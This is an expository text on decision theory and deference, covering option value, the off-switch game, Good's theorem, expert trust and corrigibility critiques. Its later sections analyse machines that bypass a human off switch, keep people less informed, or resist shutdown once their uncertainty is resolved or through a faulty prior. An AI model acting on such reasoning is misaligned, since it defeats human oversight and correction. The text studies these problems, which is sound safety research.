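The philosopher Carlo Cordasco uses Kreps's idea to argue for institutions that keep options open. He thinks people with opposed values have a reason to accept the same rules because they are uncertain about their own future values. Someone who wants to preserve a neighbourhood may later need affordable housing there, and someone who wants to build may come to value quiet streets. Other theorists had asked citizens to choose rules as if they didn't know their future place in society, but people often do know it, and then lose interest in the agreement. Cordasco thinks uncertainty about values lasts longer, since people are less able to predict what they will care about after becoming parents or changing careers.

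In Cordasco's model, a citizen can commit to *m*, commit to *f*, or give up *k* to keep both open. If *p* is the chance that the citizen will come to prefer *f*, committing to *m* has an expected loss of *p*γ, where γ is the loss from being stuck with *m* while preferring *f*. Committing to *f* has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)δ, where δ is the loss from being stuck with *f* while preferring *m*. Keeping both open is best when *k* is smaller than both expected losses. With γ = δ = 10 and *k* = 2, this is true for every *p* between 20% and 80%.

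The model assumes that citizens will know their values when they finally choose. If they have only an even chance of knowing them, the expected benefit halves and the range shrinks to between 40% and 60%. So the argument is weaker for moral questions that may never be settled than for changes in what people want from their own lives.

Cordasco proposes keeping an option open only if people can recognise it as serving values they already hold, they have a realistic way of taking it up, and keeping it is worth what must be given up. New options should start as limited trials with review dates and a way out. A trial is worth having if the chance that the option will prove valuable, multiplied by the value it would then have, is greater than the value of what must be given up for the trial. This approach works well in the cases where people learn only by acting, and it excludes Armstrong's option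 D, because nobody can reverse the destruction of most of the world.

It deals less well with the reasons for wanting fewer options. A temptation can pass the first test by serving a value that someone already holds, such as pleasure. Regular reviews also give officials more occasions to be blamed for what they didn't choose, which may make them reluctant to allow trials. These drawbacks can be added to *k*, but then citizens may disagree about whether even a small trial is worthwhile. Some trials are also only partly reversible. Cordasco suggests that a city could permit denser housing for a limited time and review the results, but ending the permission would stop new construction without removing what had already been built.

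## When to hand the choice to someone who knows more

Suppose a donor can't learn in time whether nature or health matters more, but an adviser knows which candidate utility function is correct and will act on it. If the donor hands her the whole grant, the menu of reserves, clinics and the mixed programme is worth 10, the same as if the donor were going to learn the answer before choosing. A donor who gives the two functions equal credence and decides alone can get only 6, from the mixed programme. Deferring to the adviser is therefore worth up to 4 points, even if she never explains her choice.

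Deferring is a way of keeping a menu open. The formula for choice after learning still applies, because it only requires that whoever picks the option knows which candidate utility function is right.

How much the donor gains depends on which options the adviser can choose from. An adviser with only a veto can block a bad proposal but can't replace it with a better one. Suppose the donor proposes reserves, and the adviser can only approve them or return the money, which scores 0 under both candidates. She approves if nature matters more and returns the money otherwise, so the arrangement is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. That is more than returning the money and at least as much as funding reserves without asking, but less than the mixed programme.

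### The off-switch game

The best-known model of deferring, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), gives a person this kind of veto over a machine. It starts from the worry that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The paper quotes one of its co-authors, Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

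In the game, a robot wants to maximise a person's utility but doesn't know how much utility, *U*, some action would give her. It has three choices:

- act at once, which gives her *U*
- switch itself off, which gives her 0
- propose the action and wait, after which she either lets it go ahead, for *U*, or switches it off, for 0

Each possible value of *U* corresponds to a candidate utility function. The person can't write her utility function down, but she can tell whether the proposed action is better than doing nothing, and she approves it exactly when *U* is at least 0.

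The theorem states that deferring then has at least as high an expected value as acting or switching off. If the robot thinks that *U* might be positive and might be negative, deferring is strictly better than both. The proof takes two lines:

- Deferring gives the larger of *U* and 0, which is never less than *U* and never less than 0, so its expected value is at least as high as that of either alternative.
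- If *U* might be negative, deferring sometimes does better than acting, and if *U* might be positive, it sometimes does better than switching off, so both comparisons are then strict.

The proof also shows how much the robot gains by deferring. Deferring beats acting by the probability that the action is bad times its average harm when it is bad. Deferring beats switching off by the probability that the action is good times its average benefit when it is good. The robot's incentive to defer is the smaller of these two amounts.

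The robot has a reason to keep its options open because the person's decision depends on *U*. Uncertainty alone would give an expected-value agent no such reason. If lightning, rather than the person, might switch the robot off, with a fixed probability unrelated to *U*, waiting would be worth a weighted average of 0 and the expected value of acting, which can't be more than the larger of the two.

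Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to modify a machine's utility function so that it would accept being switched off. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that approach at best produced a machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. The robot in the game strictly prefers to leave the switch working and has no reason to switch itself off.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that because people can't fully articulate what they value, machines should pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. The theorem supports one part of this general proposal. It assumes a machine that already aims at the person's utility, so it doesn't help designers give a machine that aim. Also, a machine that is certain has no strict incentive to defer. If it is sure that *U* is 5 and that the person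 will approve, acting and deferring are both worth 5.

### How the gain shrinks with confidence

Russell illustrates the theorem with Rob, a machine assistant that could book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through two versions. In the first, Rob thinks Alice's utility from the booking is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking is worth 10 on average and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is worth 8 more than booking outright because it avoids a 40% chance of a booking with an average utility of −20.

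The whole gain comes from Alice's knowledge. If Rob instead consulted a random device that approved 60% of bookings, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is less than booking outright.

In the second version, the range is −10 to 90, so Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob still does better by asking, but only by half a point. A bad booking is a quarter as likely as in the first version and does a quarter as much harm on average, so the gain from asking is a sixteenth as large.

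Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern when the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The incentive to defer grows with the spread of the distribution and shrinks as its average moves away from 0 in either direction. For Rob, the gain over booking outright would be:

| Standard deviation of Rob's belief | Average utility 10 | Average utility 40 |
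|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | less than 0.001 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 11.5 | 3.3 |

So the theorem gives even a very confident machine a reason to ask, but a trivial inconvenience may outweigh it. How strongly the machine prefers to defer depends on the beliefs its designers gave it.

### What the other rules recommend

Rob may have no probabilities for Alice's possible utilities, only the range from −40 to 60. These are the worst and best cases, and the largest regret, for each choice:

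| Choice | Worst case | Best case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | −40 | 60 | 40 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Ask Alice | 0 | 60 | 0 |

Under the worst-case rule, asking and doing nothing tie, since Alice can prevent a bad booking but can't make a hotel she dislikes worth more than 0. Under the best-case rule, asking and booking tie. Asking has a better worst case than booking and a better best case than doing nothing, so a hope-and-prepare agent, which considers both cases, ranks it above both. Hurwicz's weighted average does too, if it gives some weight to each case. Minimax regret selects asking without a tie, because Alice always makes the choice that is best for her.

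Unlike the other rules, the twofold rule doesn't rank asking above booking, because the worst result of asking (0) is lower than the best result of booking (60).

Rob doesn't need any of these rules, because asking scores at least as high as both booking and doing nothing under every candidate. This holds whatever the probabilities are and however we rescale the candidates, as long as doing nothing scores 0 under each. The donor's problem was harder because the candidates gave different rankings for every pair of grants. Few options score at least as high as the alternatives under every candidate, but handing the choice to someone who knows the right candidate does.

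Asking loses this advantage once it has a price. If Alice likes the hotel, Rob would have done slightly better to book without asking, so the candidates no longer agree. The most that Rob should then pay to ask depends on the rule:

| Rule | Range −40 to 60 | Range −10 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0 | 0 |
| Best case | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | 8 | 0.5 |
| Hurwicz average with equal weights | 20 | 5 |
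| Minimax regret | 40 | 10 |

A pessimist would do nothing rather than pay for permission, and an optimist would book without asking. Rob would pay the most to ask under minimax regret, because that rule compares the fee with the largest mistake Rob could make by booking, however unlikely. A designer who wants a machine to ask often might therefore prefer this rule, but the machine would also pester people about very improbable harms.

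### Good's theorem

The off-switch theorem resembles an older result about the value of information. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent maximising expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses, and expects to do better if the observation might change its choice. Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version of this result in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that Skyrms describes in *The Value of Knowledge*. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to another early version, in a neglected argument that Hosiasson published in 1931.

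For each possible result *e* of the observation and each option *x*, let *g*(*e*, *x*) be the probability of *e* multiplied by the expected utility of *x* given *e*. The two values differ only in the order of the operations:

- choosing now: the maximum over *x* of the sum over *e* of *g*(*e*, *x*)
- choosing after the observation: the sum over *e* of the maximum over *x* of *g*(*e*, *x*)

An informed agent could ignore the result and pick the same option every time, which would give it as much value as choosing without the result. Picking the best option for each result can't lower that value, and raises it unless a single option is best whatever the result.

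Suppose that, instead of asking Alice, Rob can read a reliable review that shows whether her utility lies in the upper or lower half of the range. In the first version of the example, the upper half averages 35 and the lower half −15. Rob will book only if the review is good, so his expected utility with the review is 0.5 × 35 = 17.5, compared with 10 if he books without it. In the second version, the halves average 65 and 15. Rob will book whether the review is good or bad, so reading it has no value.

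Ramsey's version of the proof plots an option's expected utility against the agent's credence in some claim, which gives a straight line. An agent that always picks the best option follows the upper edge of several such lines, and this edge never curves downwards. For the donor, it is flat at 6 while credence in nature is between 0.4 and 0.6, and rises to 10 at both ends. Evidence that will move the donor's credence from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1 raises the expected value from 6 to 9, but evidence that will move it only to 0.55 or 0.45 leaves the value at 6. Ramsey's agent can adjust its action by small degrees, so the edge curves everywhere and any relevant evidence is worth something.

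The proof relies on several assumptions, which Skyrms sets out:

- The observation doesn't change the options or the facts that determine their results. In a film that he describes, Costello has to keep a match dry, and lights it to make sure that it is.
- The agent is certain that it will *conditionalise*, meaning that it will replace each of its probabilities with the probability given what it observed, and that it will then choose the best option. A prisoner who expects his captor to make him believe the opposite of whatever he sees has no reason to look.
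- The agent evaluates options as in Savage's theory, where the probabilities of the states don't depend on which option it chooses.

Each of these can fail, but the theorem is also more general than Good's proof suggests. Skyrms shows that it holds even if the agent can't state what it learned, as long as the agent regards the coming change in its beliefs as learning. This means that, supposing it will end up 80% confident in a claim, the agent is already 80% confident in that claim. The theorem therefore also applies to an agent that merely thinks. A donor who will spend a week reflecting on nature and health can expect to gain from it, or at least not to lose, if the reflection is free and the donor trusts it in this way.

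Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to this theorem, but Neth points out a difference. An agent keeps its options when it learns something but gives them up when it defers. For example, Rob can still book a hotel that Alice rejects if it only listens to her, but not if it defers to her.

In the original game, deferring to Alice is worth exactly as much as hearing her verdict and then choosing, because she is always right and Rob would follow her verdict anyway. More generally, the two are worth the same if the agent would have no reason to overrule any verdict it might hear. If it would sometimes want to overrule one, for instance because the other party makes mistakes, Good's theorem still implies that it should listen, but no longer implies that it should defer.

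### Trusting someone who is only better informed

Alice knows her own utility, but most advisers are just better informed than the people who consult them. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) ask in *Deference Done Better* how a person's opinions must relate to an expert's for deferring to make sense. They answer that you defer to an expert if you would give her power of attorney over any decision. She would choose using her own probabilities but your utilities, and you would expect her choice to be at least as good as your own.

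An older principle, Reflection, requires you to adopt an expert's probabilities as soon as you learn them. This is too strict, because an expert may be unsure that her own judgement is the best available. If you know that she is the expert and she doesn't, you have information that she lacks, so you shouldn't simply copy her probabilities.

A popular repair is to adopt the opinion the expert would have if she also knew that she was the expert. But you can satisfy this principle while being certain that the expert is wrong. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, the expert gives only 20% probability to whichever of two possibilities is true. If she learned that hers was the expert opinion, she could work out which possibility was true, so the repaired principle allows you to defer to her. You must now bet on one of the two, winning 1 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong. If you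 think they are equally likely, your expected payoff from choosing yourself is 0, but if you let her choose, she will bet on the false one and you will lose 1.

Dorst and colleagues replace both principles with *total trust*. You totally trust an expert if, for every quantity *X* and every number *t*,

your expectation of *X*, given that her estimate of *X* is at least *t*, is at least *t*

They prove that you totally trust an expert exactly when you would give her power of attorney over every decision. In the hotel example, suppose Alice is no longer sure how much she would like the hotel and approves it if her estimate is at least 0. If Rob totally trusts her, it expects the hotel to be worth at least 0 when she approves, so deferring is at least as good as doing nothing. It also expects the hotel to be worth no more than 0 when her estimate is below 0, so deferring is at least as good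 as booking. The first part of the off-switch theorem therefore still holds even if Alice doesn't know her own utility, as long as Rob trusts her estimates.

For the converse, suppose total trust fails for some *X* and *t*, and the choice is between *X* and a sure amount slightly below *t*. The expert takes *X* whenever she estimates it at *t* or more, but in those cases you expect *X* to be worth less than the sure amount. You would do better to take the sure amount yourself.

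Trusting an expert on every yes-or-no question isn't enough to justify letting her decide for you. Dorst and colleagues give an example with three possible states, in which a gamble pays 29, −3 or −13. You give the states probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, so you expect to lose 0.26 by accepting. You also know that the expert will expect a gain and accept, whatever her exact opinions turn out to be. Yet your opinions satisfy a version of the trust condition for every claim about which state is true, including conditional claims. To hand over decisions, an agent also has to trust the expert's estimates of how good the options are.

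The condition also applies differently to overconfidence and underconfidence. Suppose the donor's adviser is always 90% confident in one of the two candidates but is right only 70% of the time. If she chooses among the three original grants, she picks reserves or clinics for an expected 7, compared with 6 from the mixed programme. But if the mixed programme scored 8, she would still pick one of the others, and the donor would do better without her. So the donor doesn't totally trust her, even though deferring to her is better in the first decision.

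Now suppose she is 70% confident but right 90% of the time. Any option she prefers at 70% to the one the donor would choose at 50% has an even larger advantage at 90%, because the difference in expected value between the two options is linear in the probability. The donor can therefore safely let her make any decision that depends only on which candidate is correct. Reflection would forbid this deference, since the donor shouldn't share her 70% confidence.

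Most people don't want to give someone else power of attorney over every decision. Dorst and colleagues note that you might defer to a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out your bananas. They suggest a local version of deference, limited to decisions whose results depend on a particular question. The donor could then let the adviser choose between nature and health without letting her manage the budget.

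An adviser who is still unsure which candidate is right also has to weigh the candidates' scores against each other. If she is certain, she only needs to know which option the correct candidate ranks first, but if she is 60% confident in nature, her choice depends on how many units of *u1* a unit of *u2* is worth. Even if she is excellent at judging which candidate is correct, she could choose badly by the donor's standards if her exchange rate differs from the donor's. The donor must therefore give her an exchange rate or trust her to set one.

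### Deferring for lack of confidence

People also hand over decisions when they don't expect anyone else to know more. Hill (2012), in *Confidence in preferences*, explains this by people's confidence in their own preferences. Someone may be sure that it is right to sacrifice one life to save a hundred, less sure about sacrificing one to save five, and quite unsure whether to save a gifted musician or a talented economist.

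In his model, a person has nested sets of rankings. The smallest set contains the rankings she finds most plausible, and larger sets add less plausible ones. The more important the decision, the larger the set she uses. She chooses an option only if it is at least as good as every other under every ranking in that set, and otherwise she defers. How quickly the sets grow with importance depends on how cautious she is.

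For the donor, this amounts to applying the unanimity rule to more candidate utility functions as the stakes rise. If *u1* seems slightly more plausible, the donor might use it alone to decide on a £500 grant, and so fund reserves. For a £5 million grant, the donor might also take *u2* seriously. No grant is best under both, so the donor would hand over the decision.

Hill contrasts this with the tradition that followed Kreps, in which agents keep options open because of what they expect to prefer later. People may instead defer because they are unsure now. A judge may declare a difficult case fit for appeal without expecting the higher court to do any better. Someone facing a moral dilemma may likewise consult friends before deciding, even if they expect no help from them.

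This account covers when to defer but not how much to pay for it. Hill (2015), in *Confidence as a Source of Deferral*, adds a price for people who are sure of their utilities but not of their beliefs about the world. When such a person lacks the confidence a decision calls for, deferring is worth the value of the other party's extra information plus a *cost of deciding*, which is higher for decisions that require more confidence. Suppose an investment manager charges a $500 fee and has information worth $300 to an investor. An investor who cares only about information should refuse. But if deciding alone would feel as bad as losing $400, delegating is worth $700 and the investor should pay the fee. Hill suggests this may explain why people pay for active fund management, which seems to perform too poorly to justify its cost.

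The two explanations make different predictions about small bets. If information is the only reason to delegate, someone who would pay to delegate a $1 million bet should also pay at least a little to delegate the same bet for $10, because the other person's information is just as relevant. On Hill's account, they may be confident enough to decide the small bet themselves. If they lack confidence but the fee is higher than the value of deferring, they still decide themselves, using their best single estimate of the probabilities.

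This is plausible as a description of investors, but the discomfort of deciding is a weak reason for the donor to defer. If the adviser knows no more than the donor, deferring to her spares the donor that discomfort but doesn't make the grant do more good. The case is stronger if the donor's confidence is unreliable. Rob calculates that asking Alice is worth half a point because it believes that her utility lies between −10 and 90. If the evidence supported a range from −40 to 60, asking would be worth 8 points. A machine that considers wider ranges when more is at stake will ask in some cases where its best estimate alone would not justify asking.

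## When handing over the choice stops being worthwhile

Rob, the hotel-booking assistant, gains by asking Alice because she is assumed to always give the right answer. Neth drops that assumption. Noise may distort her answer, she may lie for strategic reasons, or she may deceive herself about whether she would enjoy the hotel.

### How many mistakes deferring can survive

Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether or not she would like the hotel. When her utility could be anywhere from −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that she would like the hotel, a good booking is worth 45 on average, and a bad one is worth −5. If Rob defers, only the bookings she approves count:

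- correct approvals contribute 0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 45 = 40.5 − 40.5*e*
- mistaken approvals contribute 0.1 × *e* × (−5) = −0.5*e*

Deferring is therefore worth 40.5 − 41*e*. Booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob should defer only if *e* is below 0.5/41, or about 1.2%.

If Alice's utility lies between −40 and 60 instead, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 30 − 0.4 × *e* × 20 = 18 − 26*e*

and booking is worth 10. Rob should now defer as long as *e* is below 8/26, or about 31%.

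The limits differ so much because asking helps by preventing bad bookings and does harm mainly by losing good ones. When Rob is confident, there are few bad bookings to prevent and many good ones to lose. Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident machine will do better by not asking.

If Alice's error rate is 2% and Rob is free to ignore her answer, it would book the hotel even after she rejects it. She wrongly rejects a hotel she would like with probability 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8%, and rightly rejects one she would dislike with probability 0.1 × 0.98 = 9.8%. After a rejection there is still a 16% chance that she would like the hotel, and booking it anyway is worth about 2.8 on average. Listening to Alice and then choosing is therefore worth 40, the same as not listening, while deferring to her is worth 39.7.

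If Rob's beliefs about Alice are reasonable, it seems right for Rob to book. Neth accepts this but thinks it undermines the purpose of the off-switch game, which was meant to spare designers the task of writing down people's preferences correctly. If the machine's willingness to defer depends on its prior beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get the prior right instead, which may be just as hard. With a bad prior, the same reasoning could lead a machine to do something irreversible, such as carrying out a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange, an example Neth borrows from Russell.

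The 1.2% limit is probably too strict, because it assumes that Alice is as likely to misjudge a hotel she would love as one she would barely notice. People make more mistakes when the options are close, and those mistakes do less harm. Suppose her impression of the hotel is off by up to 10 points in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. She then gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, but the loss averages only 0.17 per answer, so asking is still worth 40.3.

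Rob can also use the other decision rules when the error rate is constant. Asking gives Alice an expected 90(1 − *e*) if the hotel is worth 90 to her, and −10*e* if it is worth −10.

- The worst-case rule gives asking a score of −10*e*. Doing nothing scores 0, so Rob does nothing at any positive error rate.
- The best-case rule gives asking 90(1 − *e*) and booking 90, so Rob books without asking at any positive error rate.
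- Minimax regret gives asking a largest regret of 90*e*, when Alice would have loved the hotel. Booking has a largest regret of 10, so Rob asks if *e* is below 10/90, or about 11%.
- A Hurwicz average with equal weights gives asking 45(1 − *e*) − 5*e* = 45 − 50*e* and booking 40, so Rob asks if *e* is below 10%.

The same calculations for the wider range of bad outcomes give the second column below.

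| Rule | Highest error rate, range −10 to 90 | Highest error rate, range −40 to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0 | 0 |
| Best case | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | 1.2% | 31% |
| Hurwicz average with equal weights | 10% | 40% |
| Minimax regret | 11% | 67% |

Minimax regret favours asking Alice even at error rates approaching 67%, when she would be wrong more often than right, because an unpredictable answer works as a hedge, just as a coin toss would. If Rob could use a random device to book with a probability of 60%, its largest regret would be 24, and asking Alice would be better only if 60*e* were below 24, or *e* below 40%. In the other version, a suitable device lowers the limit on *e* from 11% to 10%. The hedging effect, which doesn't depend on what Alice knows, is part of the reason a machine that uses this rule tolerates many mistakes.

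### Refusing free information

By Good's theorem, an expected-value agent never expects to lose by listening to free evidence, even when it won't defer. Agents that use other decision rules may refuse to listen.

Suppose Rob thinks it equally likely that Alice would gain 30 from the hotel or lose 20. A message has arrived with her answer, but Rob knows only that the chance it is correct is somewhere from 30% to 90%. He judges each option by its lowest expected value over that range.

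If Rob books without reading the message, its reliability doesn't matter, and booking is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 5. Now suppose Rob reads it first, and let *r* be the chance that it is correct:

- If the message is "yes", Alice would like the hotel with probability *r*. Booking is worth 30*r* − 20(1 − *r*) = 50*r* − 20, which could be as low as −5.
- If the message is "no", she would like the hotel with probability 1 − *r*. Booking is worth 30 − 50*r*, which could be as low as −15.

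Rob will do nothing in either case, for a value of 0. It would therefore give up as much as 5 points to avoid reading a free message.

The two worst cases contradict each other, since Rob assumes the message is unreliable after a "yes" and reliable after a "no". If Rob could commit beforehand to booking regardless of the message, it would lose nothing by reading it, so the loss comes from applying the worst-case rule again after each answer. Making Rob defer to the message doesn't help either, because the expected value is then 25*r* − 10, which could be as low as −2.5.

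Agents with precise probabilities can also refuse information if they give extra weight to bad outcomes. Neth, drawing on the philosopher Lara Buchak, explains that such agents give special weight to the risk that the evidence will mislead them. Neth argues that many people are themselves sensitive to risk and ambiguity, and may want machines that share their attitude, even though we could avoid building them.

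An expected-value agent may also refuse information if it doubts that it will respond properly. In the −10 to 90 version, Rob gains nothing by reading a hotel review. If there is a 1% chance that he will misinterpret the review and cancel the booking, reading it lowers the expected value from 40 to 39.6. Neth argues that any such doubt, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation. Advanced machines would have reason for such doubts, since exact updating is often computationally intractable and any physical system can malfunction.

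### When each side sees something different

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the machine knows about the proposed action, and also knows her own utility. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) lets each side see something the other can't. The person and the machine still want the same thing, the person is fully rational, and asking carries no penalty. The two also agree in advance on the best joint plan.

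In their main example, a person wants a machine to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has written either legacy or modern code, and only it knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| Version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

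Not running the code is worth 0. If the machine always asks, the person should approve only on version 2.0, because on version 1.0 the code would do harm on average. The expected payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. It rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which the person still approves only on version 2.0. So the best plan has the machine bypass the off switch half the time, even though the person never makes a mistake.

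Always asking loses value because the person doesn't know the type of code. If the machine could tell her, she could block both bad combinations, and always asking would be worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine can share everything it has seen, at least one optimal plan has it always defer. The same is true if the machine has no relevant information that the person lacks. If the person can share everything she has seen, or has no relevant information that the machine lacks, at least one optimal plan has the machine never defer.

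Between these extremes, better information can reduce deference. In a second example, there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

| Version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the machine always to ask and for her to approve only on version 2.0. This plan is worth 1. If she can see the whole number, always asking is worth 7/6, but running code A at once and asking only about code B is worth 8/6. She then knows that any request is about code B, so she needs to block it only on version 1.0. Giving her more information therefore leads the machine to ask her less often.

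The machine can also defer less when it has less information, when it can send more messages, or when the person can send fewer. Better information never lowers the payoff of the best plan, but it can lower the payoff if the person ignores what a request implies about the code. A machine might then gain by keeping her less informed.

The machine bypasses the person only when that serves their shared payoff, so this behavior may not be bad. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may not capture everything people care about, so designers may want the machine to defer even when it lowers that payoff. They leave open how often such situations arise in practice, but their examples show that designers can't assume that giving people better information will make a machine more willing to let them decide.

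### Fallible people and uncertain machines

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a machine that learns a person's utility function from her choices. It then proposes a new action, which it can carry out, drop or refer to her. The person may be *boundedly rational*, which in their main model means that she judges each option with some random error. She is therefore most likely to choose wrongly when two options are close. There are four cases:

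| | Machine certain of her utility | Machine uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational person | deferring ties with the best alternative | deferring is always best |
| Boundedly rational person | deferring is never best | it depends on the numbers |

Suppose the machine is certain that an action is worth 5 to a person who would approve it 90% of the time. Acting is worth 5 and deferring only 4.5, so the machine doesn't defer. An uncertain machine has to weigh the risk that the person makes a mistake against what she knows. If its belief about the action's value is normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20, deferring to a rational person is worth 4.0 more than acting. If her judgement has a random error with a standard deviation of 20, the gain falls to 1.7. If the error's standard deviation is 40, deferring is worth 0.6 less than acting.

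Uncertainty is therefore necessary for a machine to defer to a fallible person, but it isn't sufficient. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't use models that give only a single best estimate of a person's utility, as standard neural networks do. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices, a machine with a single estimate never deferred. Machines using three different approximations of the uncertainty all deferred in some cases and made similar decisions. Exact updating may be intractable, but Benavoli and colleagues argue from these results that approximating the uncertainty is still better than ignoring it. That is a good reason to design machines this way, but it doesn't restore a guarantee that they will defer.

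The person has no reason to lie to the machine, because it is trying to maximise her utility. But she can still make honest mistakes or deceive herself.

The four cases change when the person has several utility functions and can't compare some options. If she has to choose anyway, she may weigh the functions differently each time and so reverse her earlier choices. A machine that assumes she has a single utility function will mistake her for a boundedly rational person. If it is also certain of her utility, it will never defer to her.

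Benavoli and colleagues let the person say that two options are incomparable, and have the machine learn several utility functions. The machine then compares its choices by dominance, rejecting an option only if another is better on the utility functions taken together. If the person is rational, no alternative dominates deferring, whether or not the machine is uncertain. If she is boundedly rational, a machine that has no uncertainty always has a better alternative to deferring, but whether an uncertain machine has one again depends on the case.

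They describe this as recovering the original results, but the new result is weaker when the person is rational and the machine is uncertain. Deferring was originally the best choice, and now it is only a choice that no other dominates. Suppose a proposed grant scores 10 for nature and −2 for health, while doing nothing scores 0 on both. The person can't rank the two options, so she keeps things as they are. Deferring then yields (0, 0) and acting yields (10, −2). Neither dominates the other, so the machine needs another rule to keep it from acting.

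### Fully updated deference

A machine that defers in order to learn may stop deferring once it has nothing left to learn. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that making machines uncertain of their utility function therefore fails as a way to make them accept shutdown.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with a machine that thinks people might want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer reaches for the off switch, so it rules out the first theory. Suppose the best possible outcome under the correct theory is worth 100. If the machine guesses between the other two theories, or makes half of each product, it expects 50. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue their own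 aims, which might be worth 70 by the standard of the correct theory, so shutdown looks better than guessing.

But the machine can also resist shutdown, find out which theory is correct and then act on it. The value of doing this is 100 minus whatever it loses by resisting, so shutdown is better only if that loss is more than 30. A machine that foresees this has a reason to resist from the start, even while still uncertain.

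Even if the machine never resolves all its uncertainty, what remains won't give it a reason to keep deferring. Like the donor who expected to learn nothing more, an expected-value agent that can't learn any more behaves as if it were certain of the average of its remaining candidate utility functions. If designers made the machine believe that watching people reveals nothing about the correct utility function, it would have no reason to think that people would choose better than it would. And if people's behaviour is good under all the remaining candidates, a capable machine can probably find something that is even better under all of them.

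The objection matters when the machine's candidate utility functions, or its way of learning which one is correct, leave out what people actually want. The machine then ends up with the wrong utility function and has no reason to let people correct it. If it ends up with the right one, the objection doesn't matter, because people would have little reason to switch it off.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how one programming error can have this effect. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) A machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the machine value the risky action at either 2 or 54. The faulty machine is still uncertain, and it could still learn from the person's orders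 which case it is in. But in both cases it rates the risky action above the safe one and above shutting down, which is worth 0, so no order will stop it. There is a 5% chance that the machine is faulty and the risky action is worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The person can't make up this loss in the other cases, because no outcome is worth more than 2.

Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem. Suppose Rob is certain that Alice's utility from the hotel lies between 10 and 90, when she would actually hate it. Rob will then interpret every rejection as a mistake. No amount of evidence can correct this, because Rob assigned the truth zero probability.

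Astral Codex Ten reports Russell's replies to the MIRI argument, along with Yudkowsky's answers. One reply is that specifying a way to learn human values is easier than specifying the values themselves, just as writing a correct algorithm for square roots is easier than guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct learning rule would probably be much simpler than a full account of human values. But nobody has such a rule, and if a machine learns the wrong utility function, having learned it from people doesn't make the machine easier to shut down.

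Russell also maintains that the machine would still let people switch it off, for the reasons given in the original game, and adds that its beliefs start out vague and converge gradually. This reply is fair if the machine learns mainly from people's attempts to correct it, but weaker if it can learn just as much by watching people after it has disabled the switch.

### Giving shutdown strict priority

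Designers could instead require the machine to obey a shutdown order whatever it believes. In Carey's example, if the machine always shuts down when told to, the person can order the safe action first and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But this approach fails if the faulty machine can avoid situations where the order would reach it.

Rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown doesn't reliably help either. If the reward is large, the machine shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward equals what the machine would otherwise expect to get, the machine accepts shutdown when avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, but avoids the button when doing so would leave it slightly better off. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, verified module that works even if the rest of the system contains errors, and that the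 machine needs some incentive to keep the module.

Benavoli and colleagues look for a utility function that gives a machine an incentive to obey a shutdown order. A fixed bonus for obeying isn't enough. If the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 3, a machine with 34 tasks left gains 102 by ignoring the order. An infinite bonus would make the machine obey but also make it useless, because infinity plus 2 is no worse than infinity plus 3.

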